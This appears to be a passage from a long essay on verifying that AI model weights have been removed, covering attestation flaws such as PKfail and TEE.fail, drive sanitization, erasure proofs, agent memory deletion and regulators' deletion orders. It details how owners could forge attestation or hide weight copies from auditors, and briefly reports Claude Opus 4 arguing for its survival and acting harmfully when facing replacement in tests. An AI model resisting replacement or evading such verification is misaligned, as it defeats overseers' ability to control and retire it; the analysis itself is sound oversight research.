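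Finally, attestation gives no information about a machine that never reports, so it can't by itself show that no copy exists.

Attestation can strengthen other evidence. The auditor could have the server start a small inspection program that reads every drive and lists what it finds. Attestation would then show that the list came from the inspection program and not from a compromised operating system. Each drive would also need to attest to its own firmware.

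Attestation can help more with removal if the developer plans ahead. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep customers from seeing the machine-learning model on devices they have bought. The model is stored encrypted on the device, and the manufacturer's service releases the key only after the device passes attestation. A developer that handled all its weights this way could retire a model by having the service refuse every request for its key. Encrypted copies would then be useless even if nobody knew where they were. As with OpenAI's rekeying, this does not affect copies already decrypted, and anyone who can forge an attestation report could obtain the key.

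### PKfail: a test key in real products

A signature check protects a machine only if the signing key stays secret. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models, including some servers, used a test key as the master key for secure boot, a problem it named PKfail. The firmware company AMI had supplied the key as a sample for manufacturers to replace with their own, and its certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one such key had leaked, so anyone who found it could approve their own boot software on the affected machines.

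Several manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro, responded with security advisories and new firmware. A machine is safe from this problem once its owner installs firmware with a proper key. Machines that no longer get updates keep the test key, and reflashing one with the manufacturer's last official firmware would put the key back.

PKfail is worse for secure boot than for measured boot. On an affected machine, secure boot could be enabled and working as designed but still accept an intruder's software. That software would have a different digest, which would change the final value in the register. An auditor would miss the intrusion by checking only whether secure boot was enabled, but should notice it by comparing the measurements.

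### checkm8: boot code that nobody can repair

The fixed code at the start of the chain can have flaws too. In September 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the first code that runs on many Apple chips. It affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, and later work showed that it also affected the T2 chip, which was the root of trust in many Macs.

Apple couldn't fix the flaw in its boot code with an update, because no update can change that code. Its newer chips don't have the flaw, but the older ones always will. Baker and colleagues cite it as an example of a permanent vulnerability.

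Using checkm8 requires physical access to the device, and its effect doesn't survive a restart, so it is not much use to a remote intruder. But a device's owner always has physical access, so these restrictions give little assurance to an auditor who doesn't trust the owner.

Each of AMD's processors derives its attestation keys from a secret inside the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract this secret from Milan, a generation of server processors that AMD launched in 2021. Someone with the secret could presumably sign reports that show the latest firmware on a chip running an outdated version. An auditor relying on reports from Milan servers should therefore want additional evidence.

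### The physical attacks of autumn 2025

Server processors from Intel and AMD can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can hide a customer's computation from the cloud provider and sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. The AI industry uses the broader term confidential computing.

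Researchers published three attacks on TEEs in autumn 2025. In each, they placed a device between the server's memory and its motherboard:

- Battering RAM came from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham. The device cost less than 50 euros and extracted protected data from servers with the older DDR4 memory.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also affected Intel servers with DDR4 memory.
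- TEE.fail, from the same group as WireTap, extended the attack to current servers with DDR5 memory, from both Intel and AMD.

*TEE.fail* is the most important attack for attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted a key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign valid reports for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for work running on an unprotected graphics processor by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and in both cases an auditor would have seen correct signatures.

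Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. According to Schneier, the attack also requires control of the operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for an intruder, but the server's owner already has it.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the new research doesn't change its earlier position on physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about a related method from a group that included KU Leuven and Birmingham researchers.

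A repair would be difficult in any case. The processors encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, which gives an observer patterns to exploit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fixing this requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't do it with an update. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable to anyone who can open them. Intel's earlier design for PCs was stronger, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Large AI models need more than that, and the server design protects up to a terabyte.

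### An intruder or the owner

The manufacturers' position is fair for the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mostly worries about other customers, remote hackers and curious administrators. It has little reason to expect the cloud company to open the machine and attach a device to its memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes this as trusting the company to host the hardware but not to operate the software, and argues that the 2025 attacks confirm that the manufacturers chose the right limits for what their hardware protects against.

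When a model is being removed, the auditor may need protection against the owner of the servers. A developer that wants to keep the model has the servers in its own building, can take as long as it likes and practise on spare machines. A cost of $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. A valid attestation report is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder hasn't changed the boot software, but weak evidence that the developer hasn't.

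The usual response is to check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a standard attestation report contains no evidence that the server is somewhere physically protected. It proposes matching the processor's report with a second one, signed by a TPM that has a certificate from the cloud provider. A verifier could then confirm that the server is in the provider's data centre and out of the customer's reach. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects have been adopting such checks since TEE.fail, and some go further by accepting only specific processors they know to be in secure places. Birkholz and colleagues had already described this narrower kind of trust as a defence against people who possess the device.

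Location checks shift trust to the cloud provider, so they help only if the provider has no interest in the result. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host for this reason. A developer that rents its servers from an unrelated company could meet that condition. Google could not meet it for Gemini in its own data centres, because it would be issuing the location certificates for its own audit. Other developers use cloud providers that are also their major investors, which is better than self-certification but not really neutral. An auditor without a neutral host could ask for seals, cameras or unannounced inspections around the servers, and would then rely on these at least as much as on the signed reports.

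### Signatures as a shared dependency

The failures so far have affected particular keys or chips. A weakness in a widely used signature scheme would affect many more systems, because servers rely on signatures to accept firmware updates, prove that a chip is genuine and authenticate attestation reports.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

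The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect attestation. AMD's processors, for example, sign their reports with ECDSA, which is not a post-quantum standard. ECDSA is therefore a candidate for replacement regardless of what the companies found, but that isn't evidence that anyone can forge an AMD report today. Such a forgery would be worse than TEE.fail because the forger wouldn't need access to the server or its key.

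The NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing. If unchangeable code checks signatures with a weak algorithm, no update can fix it, just as no update could fix the flaw behind checkm8. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. AI servers bought earlier for ordinary commercial use may stay in service for years with the old algorithms.

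The new standards may eventually be replaced. According to Otto, separate work by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them, including one for signatures. The company found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. It would therefore be sensible to buy hardware that supports more than one signature algorithm.

Attestation reports can also lose their value as evidence over time. An operator might keep a server's 2026 attestation as proof that the server was clean when the model was retired. If someone learns to forge that type of signature in 2030, the operator could fake a convincing 2026 report, so even a genuine one would no longer prove much. The operator can avoid this by giving the auditor a copy in 2026, since the auditor's own dated copy doesn't depend on the signature remaining secure.

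### What RAND expects between rivals

Baker and colleagues consider an agreement between states that distrust each other, where attestation would matter most but have the least to rely on. They describe six ways to verify how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, one to record network traffic and the other to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

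The on-chip method would need secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody could disable it without leaving signs. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for those signs. Each chip would also need a signing key that its owner can't read or replace. The chip could then sign certificates stating which model, code and data it had used. The owner must also be unable to withhold certificates, because a state that could discard unfavorable ones would prove very little by presenting the rest.

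Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips are secure enough for this. They note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' protections. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware experts told the RAND team that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products. Baker and colleagues allow that existing protections may be good enough, but the attacks of autumn 2025 make that harder to believe when the owner is the suspect.

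Repairing weak hardware could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see an advantage in separate monitoring devices, which inspectors could design for security alone and add to existing chips.

Rivals may also distrust the chip's designer. If an American company designs the chips, China has no obvious reason to trust the company's signing keys or reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could create the reference values together by simulating an approved start-up in an environment that both accept. An open design such as Caliptra would help, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip uses that design and isn't a decoy.

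Relying on firmware to report on itself is a related weakness. To rule out concealed changes, Baker and colleagues propose taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one at a time and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips, so it can only cover a sample, which could easily miss a single altered chip.

The proposed regime is designed for large-scale computing, which limits what it could do to verify removal. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and they suggest exempting users with small numbers of chips from some checks. That is reasonable for monitoring the training of new frontier models, but, as Barnett points out, a cluster of only a few processors can run an existing model. The monitoring devices would also have some margin of error. In a data centre with 10,000 processors, a 1% margin is 100 processors,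 enough to fill twelve servers like the one in the example.

People may be a better source than chips on whether a developer has kept a secret copy. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simpler and closer to ready than the technical methods, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A hidden data centre needs a large staff, but one person can keep a drive with the old weights on it, so there may be nobody else to report it.

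## Proving that storage and memory have been erased

Attestation doesn't reveal old weights lying unused on a server's drives. An operator that no longer needs the server's data can erase all of it instead of searching for the weights. The auditor then needs evidence that the erasure worked.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual guide to erasing storage is NIST Special Publication 800-88, whose second revision came out on 26 September 2025. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The July 2025 draft describes three methods. The final version keeps them, according to *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), a guide from Jetico, which sells wiping software.

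- Clearing overwrites every location that a user can reach, or resets the device if it doesn't allow overwriting. It stops somebody who reads the drive in the ordinary way.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the drive usable. It mostly relies on special erase commands built into the drive, or on destroying an encryption key.
- Destroying gives the same protection as purging and makes the drive unusable.

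Clearing is not enough for drives that held a frontier model's weights, because anyone determined to recover them could probably pay for a laboratory to do it. Flash drives are a particular problem because they contain more memory than users can reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity but only 900 GB that the user can reach. The drive moves data around to spread wear, so old data may remain in the part the user can't overwrite.

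The draft of NIST's media sanitization guidelines advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless their data is in the lowest security category, because drives now pack data more densely and use harder materials. Burning and melting remain acceptable. The final version refers organisations to outside standards such as IEEE 2883 for detailed techniques, according to NIST's release announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025).

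### Verifying and validating

NIST distinguishes verifying an erasure from validating it. The operator verifies it by checking that the erase operation finished as planned, mostly by looking at the tool's completion status, any errors and the health of the drive. Validating it means deciding whether the result is good enough for the data concerned. For example, a degausser, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, may finish without errors on a flash drive and so pass verification, but the erasure should fail validation because magnetism doesn't erase flash.

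According to Jetico, the final version no longer expects organisations to read back a sample of the drive's contents unless their own policy requires it. This is reasonable for a company wiping its own old laptops, since it has no reason to deceive itself, but less suitable for an auditor who distrusts the operator or the drive. The drive itself reports the completion status, and iLOBleed showed that a device's own reports can be unreliable.

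The operator should also complete a certificate for each drive, recording its serial number, the erasure method and tool, and the names of the people who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation loses track of its drives earlier, these certificates show that it erased particular drives but not that it erased all of them.

### The drive that kept everything

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested whether drives erase the data they report erasing. The team filled drives with a recognisable pattern, ran the built-in erase command, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly.

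Eight of the 12 drives reported that they supported the erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the team couldn't tell whether it had deleted the key. Four of the other seven erased reliably. Two had a bug that could leave almost everything in place, but they correctly reported that the command had failed. The last one reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

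Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. None of the techniques for erasing a single file worked. The drives had between 6% and 25% more memory than advertised, and one contained up to 16 old copies of some files. The equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000, and the team thought a simpler version could cost $200.

Twelve drives from 2011 are a poor guide to how often current drives fail, but they show that an ordinary bug can cause a false report of success without any intruder.

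Checking has become easier since then. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024), a talk by the chair of the IEEE working group on storage security, explains that an erase could previously leave a drive's data and error-correction codes mismatched, so every later read failed and nobody could check the result. A newer specification for NVMe drives, a common type of fast flash drive, lets the drive return its raw contents after an erase. Two readings of the same location may differ, because manufacturers don't want to reveal how reliable their memory is. The drive's own firmware still supplies the readings, so this feature is better at catching bugs than at catching a drive that somebody has altered. In 2024, Suhler's group was still only exploring a certification programme for erase functions.

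Many drives purge themselves with a block erase, which resets whole sections of memory at once. Buddhanoy (2026) shows in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* that data can persist after a block erase, and develops a method to recover it. Sloppy practice is probably a more common problem. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) recovered old data from 76 of 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new, but found no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive ones.

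### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erase, in which the operator destroys the key to encrypted data, also covers a drive's hidden capacity. It typically takes a fraction of a second on a drive of any size. For cloud storage it may be the only option, since customers can't reach the physical drives.

Cryptographic erase works only under certain conditions. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it if anyone might have stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption. The operator must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies left with a third party. A developer that saves checkpoints over months of training could easily break the first condition by saving one unencrypted.

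An inspector can't confirm a cryptographic erase by reading the drive, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. The evidence has to be about the key. Suhler asks how anyone could prove that all copies of a key are gone, and leaves the question open. A typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to write on a piece of paper, so a secret copy of the key is much easier to keep than a secret copy of the weights. Hardware that never releases its keys helps, provided the key was created inside it.

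An operator whose model must never be recovered should destroy the encryption key immediately and the drives later, because someone may break the encryption one day.

Rekeying, which OpenAI began in July 2026, achieves less than destroying the keys, and its effect depends on which keys the operator replaces. Many systems encrypt the data with an inner key and encrypt that key with an outer one. If the operator replaces only the outer key, somebody who already has the inner key can still read the weights. Replacing both prevents this for the main copy, but not for copies elsewhere.

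| Copy of the weights | After full rekeying | After destroying every old and new key |
|---|---|---|
| Main copy in restricted storage | Readable with the new key | Unreadable |
| Old encrypted backup | Readable with the old key, if anyone has it | Unreadable |
| Decrypted copy | Readable | Readable |

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so every machine that ever ran it held a readable copy, at least in memory and perhaps on disk. An operator using cryptographic erase therefore still needs a list of those machines. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from government agencies, recommends irretrievably deleting models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them. An operator that had done this from the start would have far fewer machines to check.

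### What an agent remembers

Destroying keys can also fail to erase data when a system writes new records from old ones, as an AI agent does with its memory. Suppose a user tells an agent her door code. The agent summarises the day's conversation and later uses the summary to update her profile. If she asks it to forget the original message, the code may still be in the summary and the profile.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested how often secrets survive deletion. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a language model write the memory, and deleted the messages that contained the secrets. They then searched for the secrets as an attacker with every file and all the current keys would. They recovered 70 of the 71 after ordinary deletion, and still recovered 67 when they gave each record its own key and destroyed the relevant keys.

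Their own method, Linera, left none. It derives the encryption key for each new record from the keys of everything the model had access to when it wrote that record. Destroying the original message's key then makes every record based on it unreadable, including backup copies, without anyone having to find them first.

Linera also erases many harmless records, because it can't identify which parts of a conversation the model used. If a record draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the record's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)ᶠ. If the user deletes 1% of messages, a record based on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), but one based on 130 has about a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰). In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the records when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.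 Answers based on the smaller records were also better, so the extra erasure seems manageable if developers design for it.

Memory software can also have simpler faults. Ameur and colleagues found that when mem0, an open-source memory program, deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

An operator that retires an agent completely can erase its whole memory and all the keys without knowing which records came from which. The operator needs to know this when a successor inherits part of the memory or when some of it is kept as a record. Even Linera can't erase data copied out before the deletion or a secret the user repeated in another message, and it doesn't change what the model's weights contain.

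### Filling the memory

The methods above depend on the drive's report or on the operator's account of its keys. Perito and Tsudik (2010) instead proposed a proof of secure erasure. The checker makes the device fill its memory with data the checker chose, so that nothing else fits.

In the simplest version, the checker sends enough fresh random data to fill all the writable memory and asks the device to send it back. Suppose the memory holds n bits and malware occupies k of them. The remaining n − k bits can be in only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states, while the random data could be any of 2ⁿ sequences. The device's chance of returning the right sequence is therefore at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ, or 2⁻ᵏ. Malware that occupied 10 bytes (80 bits) would pass at most about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

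Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik's device returns a keyed digest, which depends on both the data and a key. The checker knows the data and can compute the same digest. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to keep everything until then. If it had the key at the start, it could compute the digest as the data came in and throw the data away.

The checker must supply the data used to fill the drive. If the operator chose that data, it could be encrypted weights, which look random to anyone without the key.

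Unlike attestation, this method doesn't need a secret key inside the device that someone might extract. It also removes the main weakness of a completion status, because a device that hasn't stored the data can't compute the right answer. But the result applies only to one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) counts a protocol as secure if the device's entire writable memory matches the checker's data at some step, so somebody could load the weights again afterwards from another copy.

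Software-based memory erasure protocols aim to put a possibly infected device into a clean state, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) explain in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They don't aim to prevent a laboratory from recovering what was there before, so drives that held weights would still need to be purged or destroyed.

### Known size and no outside help

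The proof assumes that the checker knows how much memory the device has. Any memory the checker doesn't know about, such as the hidden capacity of flash drives, stays untouched, even if the mathematics is sound.

It also assumes that the device gets no outside help, because another computer could store the data and compute the answer. For a small wireless device, enforcing this may mean jamming its signals or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks them.

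Bursuc and colleagues replace the ban on outside help with the weaker assumption that outside help is slow. The device first fills its memory with data. The checker then asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data, one at a time, and times each answer. A helper further away than the device can't reply within the time limit. In two of their protocols, the checker avoids sending so much data by sending a short starting value, from which the device computes enough data to fill its memory. The computation is designed so that recomputing a missing block would take too long.

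Timing alone isn't enough to prove erasure. Bursuc and colleagues, including Trujillo-Rasua, found that Trujillo-Rasua's timed protocol from 2019 did not account for devices that prepare answers in advance or discard data they will no longer need.

*Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) offers another way to strengthen the guarantee. Its method either confirms that a machine contains only what a trusted local checker chose or reveals that it contains something else. The method needs no secrets or trusted hardware, and it works however much computing power the adversary has. But the checker needs a source of truly random numbers and the specifications of the machine's chipset and device controllers. A server may contain dozens of controllers from many manufacturers, so getting all the specifications could be harder than running the protocol. *TrustCheckpoints*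 (2025) continues this work for small embedded devices.

### A server with 33 terabytes

An AI server with eight accelerators that have 141 GB of memory each (about 1.1 TB in all), 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of disk can hold about 33.1 TB. Filling it at 50 GB per second takes about 660 seconds, or 11 minutes. Computing a digest requires reading everything back, which takes another 11 minutes at the same speed. Filling 1,000 such servers one after another would take nearly eight days, but an auditor could fill many at once.

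The checker needs to fill the accelerators' memory and main memory as well as the disk, even though this memory loses its contents when the server is off. Otherwise, 3.1 TB of memory could hold the weights while the disk is being filled.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB. A proof that covers 98% of the server leaves about 660 GB unverified, which is enough to hold the whole model. To leave less than 500 GB unverified, the proof has to cover more than 98.5%.

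Coverage depends on how many random blocks the checker requests. A server that holds only a share c of the data answers all r requests correctly with probability cʳ. The table shows how many requests bring this probability below 1 in 1,000.

| Share covered | Storage left over | Questions needed | Does the 500 GB model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,313 GB | 66 | Yes, six times |
| 98% | 663 GB | 342 | Yes, once |
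| 99% | 331 GB | 688 | No |
| 99.9% | 33 GB | 6,905 | No |

This calculation is simplified, and the published protocols have somewhat stricter bounds. But even 6,905 questions would take a server only seconds, so high coverage is not the difficult part. Verifiers also have to add up the results across machines, because 331 GB left over on each of two servers makes 662 GB.

The total of 33.1 TB is uncertain. If the disks are flash drives with 6% to 25% hidden capacity, like those in the 2011 tests, they have another 1.8 to 7.5 TB. Even a proof that covered all of the advertised capacity would then leave more than enough space for the model. The auditor needs to know the physical capacity, and must either rely on the manufacturer for it or examine a drive of the same type.

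In a data centre, a server may be able to fetch data from another machine's memory over the network faster than from its own disk, so it is hard to detect outside help with a time limit. But an inspector can unplug the server's network cables, which is much easier than shielding a wireless device. The inspector would need to be present and to check for wireless hardware.

The chip that holds the boot firmware typically has tens of megabytes of storage. A 32 MB chip could hold less than one part in 15,000 of the model, but it has plenty of room for an implant like BlackLotus, which took up about 80 kilobytes. The chip is only about a millionth of the server's storage, so a proof that covered 99.9% of the total could miss it. Although an auditor can rule out a complete copy of a large model without covering every byte, ruling out an implant requires checking every chip that could hold one.

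### Tests on microcontrollers

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) is the first direct comparison of these protocols on real devices. It tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small, cheap computers inside everyday electronics, with a laptop about a metre away as the checker.

With the fastest available hash function, the protocols took between 1.3 and 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 kilobytes and produce the proof. No protocol was best in every setting. The fastest guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, while Perito and Tsudik's original protocol covers all of it but has no formal security proof. For the protocols that tolerate a distant helper, Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 timed questions, which gives 90% coverage. They considered the hundreds of questions needed for 99% coverage too slow on such devices.

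The experiment measured speed and did not erase a whole device. Each program overwrote a block of fixed size, at most 8 of the 440 kilobytes on the largest microcontroller, because a bigger block might have overwritten the program while it was running. The protocol's code has to occupy some of the memory, and that part needs a separate check.

These tests don't demonstrate an erasure proof on AI hardware. The server in the example has about four billion times as much storage as the largest block erased in the tests. Its accelerators and drives also have their own firmware, which handles the checker's data as it enters and leaves. Baker and colleagues note that many technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested. A trial of erasure proofs would be fairly cheap, since a developer could start by disconnecting one retired server from the network and letting an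 outside team try to cheat the check.

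## Orders, promises and standards for deleting or retiring models

Regulators that have ordered companies to delete AI models have asked for much less than proof of erasure, mostly accepting the company's own statement, sometimes under oath, that it complied. Developers that retire a model by choice often keep its weights.

### Everalbum: deletion under oath

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. It had also used customers' photos to develop its own models. The FTC finalized the settlement by a 4–0 vote in early May, according to Orrick's *FTC settles with photo app developer over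 its facial recognition technology* (2021).

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete or destroy:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from pictures of faces) from users who had not expressly agreed to them
- within 90 days, all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users

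Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the last requirement an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy cases, but neither had to give up the algorithms it had built with the data.

For each item, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the deletion was complete. The oath gives the signer a strong personal reason not to lie, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because an executive who doesn't know about a forgotten checkpoint can swear in good faith that everything is gone. OpenAI apparently made an honest mistake of this kind when it overlooked a checkpoint in July 2026. The Everalbum order did not require a list of copies, a particular method of deletion or an outside examiner.

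The order gave the FTC powers to investigate. Everalbum had to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance and produce them within ten days of a written request. FTC staff could interview anyone at the company who agreed, and could pose as customers. Posing as a customer is a reasonable way to find out whether a company still sells a model, but it wouldn't reveal a copy that nobody uses. The order doesn't require the FTC to use these powers or to publish the sworn statements.

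The only exception to the deletion was for material that the law or a government agency required Everalbum to keep, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. Everalbum then had to describe what it was keeping and why, and swear to the deletion within 30 days after the obligation ended. This is the only part of the order that required anything like an inventory.

### Later orders

Everalbum did not have to contact anyone who might have received a copy of its models. The FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own copies of the images and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties that had received them. Instructing a contractor to delete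 something is weaker than confirming that it did. Finding all the contractors may also have been hard, since the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had done many of its contractor security assessments orally, without keeping records.

In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model. The model estimated whether Apple's customers had enough money to cover their App Store purchases, and Alipay had built it with data that the Korean app Kakao Pay supplied without users' consent. The PIPC (2025) announcement gave no deadline and did not state what evidence of the destruction Alipay would have to provide. It referred to "a model", but Alipay had updated the model with new data that arrived every day from June 2019 to May 2024, so there were presumably many versions. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the order covered all of them.

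The PIPC checks compliance with its orders. In December 2025 it reviewed 108 orders and recommendations with deadlines in the first half of the year and reported that companies had dealt with 103 of them. Those 103 include cases where the company had only submitted a plan, according to *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025), which doesn't mention Alipay's model. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reported that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026, but that case was about users' consent, not whether the model still existed.

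Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, writes in IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* that European authorities have so far focused on the underlying data rather than the models. He advises companies to build systems that let them delete a whole model if ordered to, and adds that regulators already ask for proof that this is possible. Such proof is useful, but it doesn't show that a company has deleted a model. The PIPC's April 2025 order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek included follow-up audits, but it required DeepSeek to delete exported user data, not a model.

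In the most recent American case, the FTC asked for less than it did in Everalbum's. The dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of anything. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

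The formal certificate therefore seems to have covered only the photos, while the claim about the models went to a politician's office that had no way to inspect Clarifai's servers. Clarifai also said that it had not shared the data with third parties, but customers could still have received a model trained on it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or in derived models, and that Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used them. Up to twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion, long enough for copies to spread.

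### Retired models that still exist

Developers retire most models because they have better ones, and no regulator is involved. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve, for at least the lifetime of the company, the weights of all models it had released and of all models it deployed for significant internal use from then on.

A promise to keep a model is much easier to check than a promise to delete one, because Anthropic can show that it still has a model by running it.

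A model that Anthropic lists as "retired" may still be running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired models fail, but this applies only to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google also offer Claude models and set their own retirement dates, so a model on Anthropic's retired list may still be available through them. Anthropic can also make exceptions on its own platforms. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. The company did not commit to doing this for other models.

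Other developers have been less formal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for historians. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5. Anyone with a copy can preserve the model, so xAI can no longer ensure its removal.

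### Whether to keep the weights

Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping weights. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have interests that retirement affects, though the company calls this its most speculative reason. Anthropic also cites safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in harmful ways when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less concerning if it doesn't destroy them.

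After an incident, as with OpenAI's lock-down, the weights are also evidence. Because a deletion can't be reversed, keeping the weights leaves the developer free to decide later whether to destroy them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of this but objects to the safety reason. In his essay *On model weight preservation*, he argues that a company that adopts a policy to avoid provoking its AI should not have deployed that AI.

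Haggstrom worries most about a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release, for example because it can help design biological weapons. Somebody might steal the preserved weights, or an AI might copy them out. He thinks that Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and so should not have made it without exceptions. This objection is strong for a model with dangerous abilities that no other available model has, but weak for Claude Opus 3, which dates from March 2024 and which many freely downloadable models have since overtaken.

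A reader of the essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it until it was permanently deleted on a fixed date. That would preserve the evidence while it is most useful. The operator would still have to show on that date that no copies remained, and by then more people would have had access to the weights.

The promise also depends on Anthropic's survival. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, proposes arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes. Otherwise, the weights could go to whoever buys its assets. The Everalbum order dealt with this better, since it bound Everalbum's successors and required notice of any bankruptcy within 14 days. Anthropic's commitment also doesn't cover the case where a court or regulator orders the company to destroy a model, though the order would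 presumably prevail.

### Copies beyond recall

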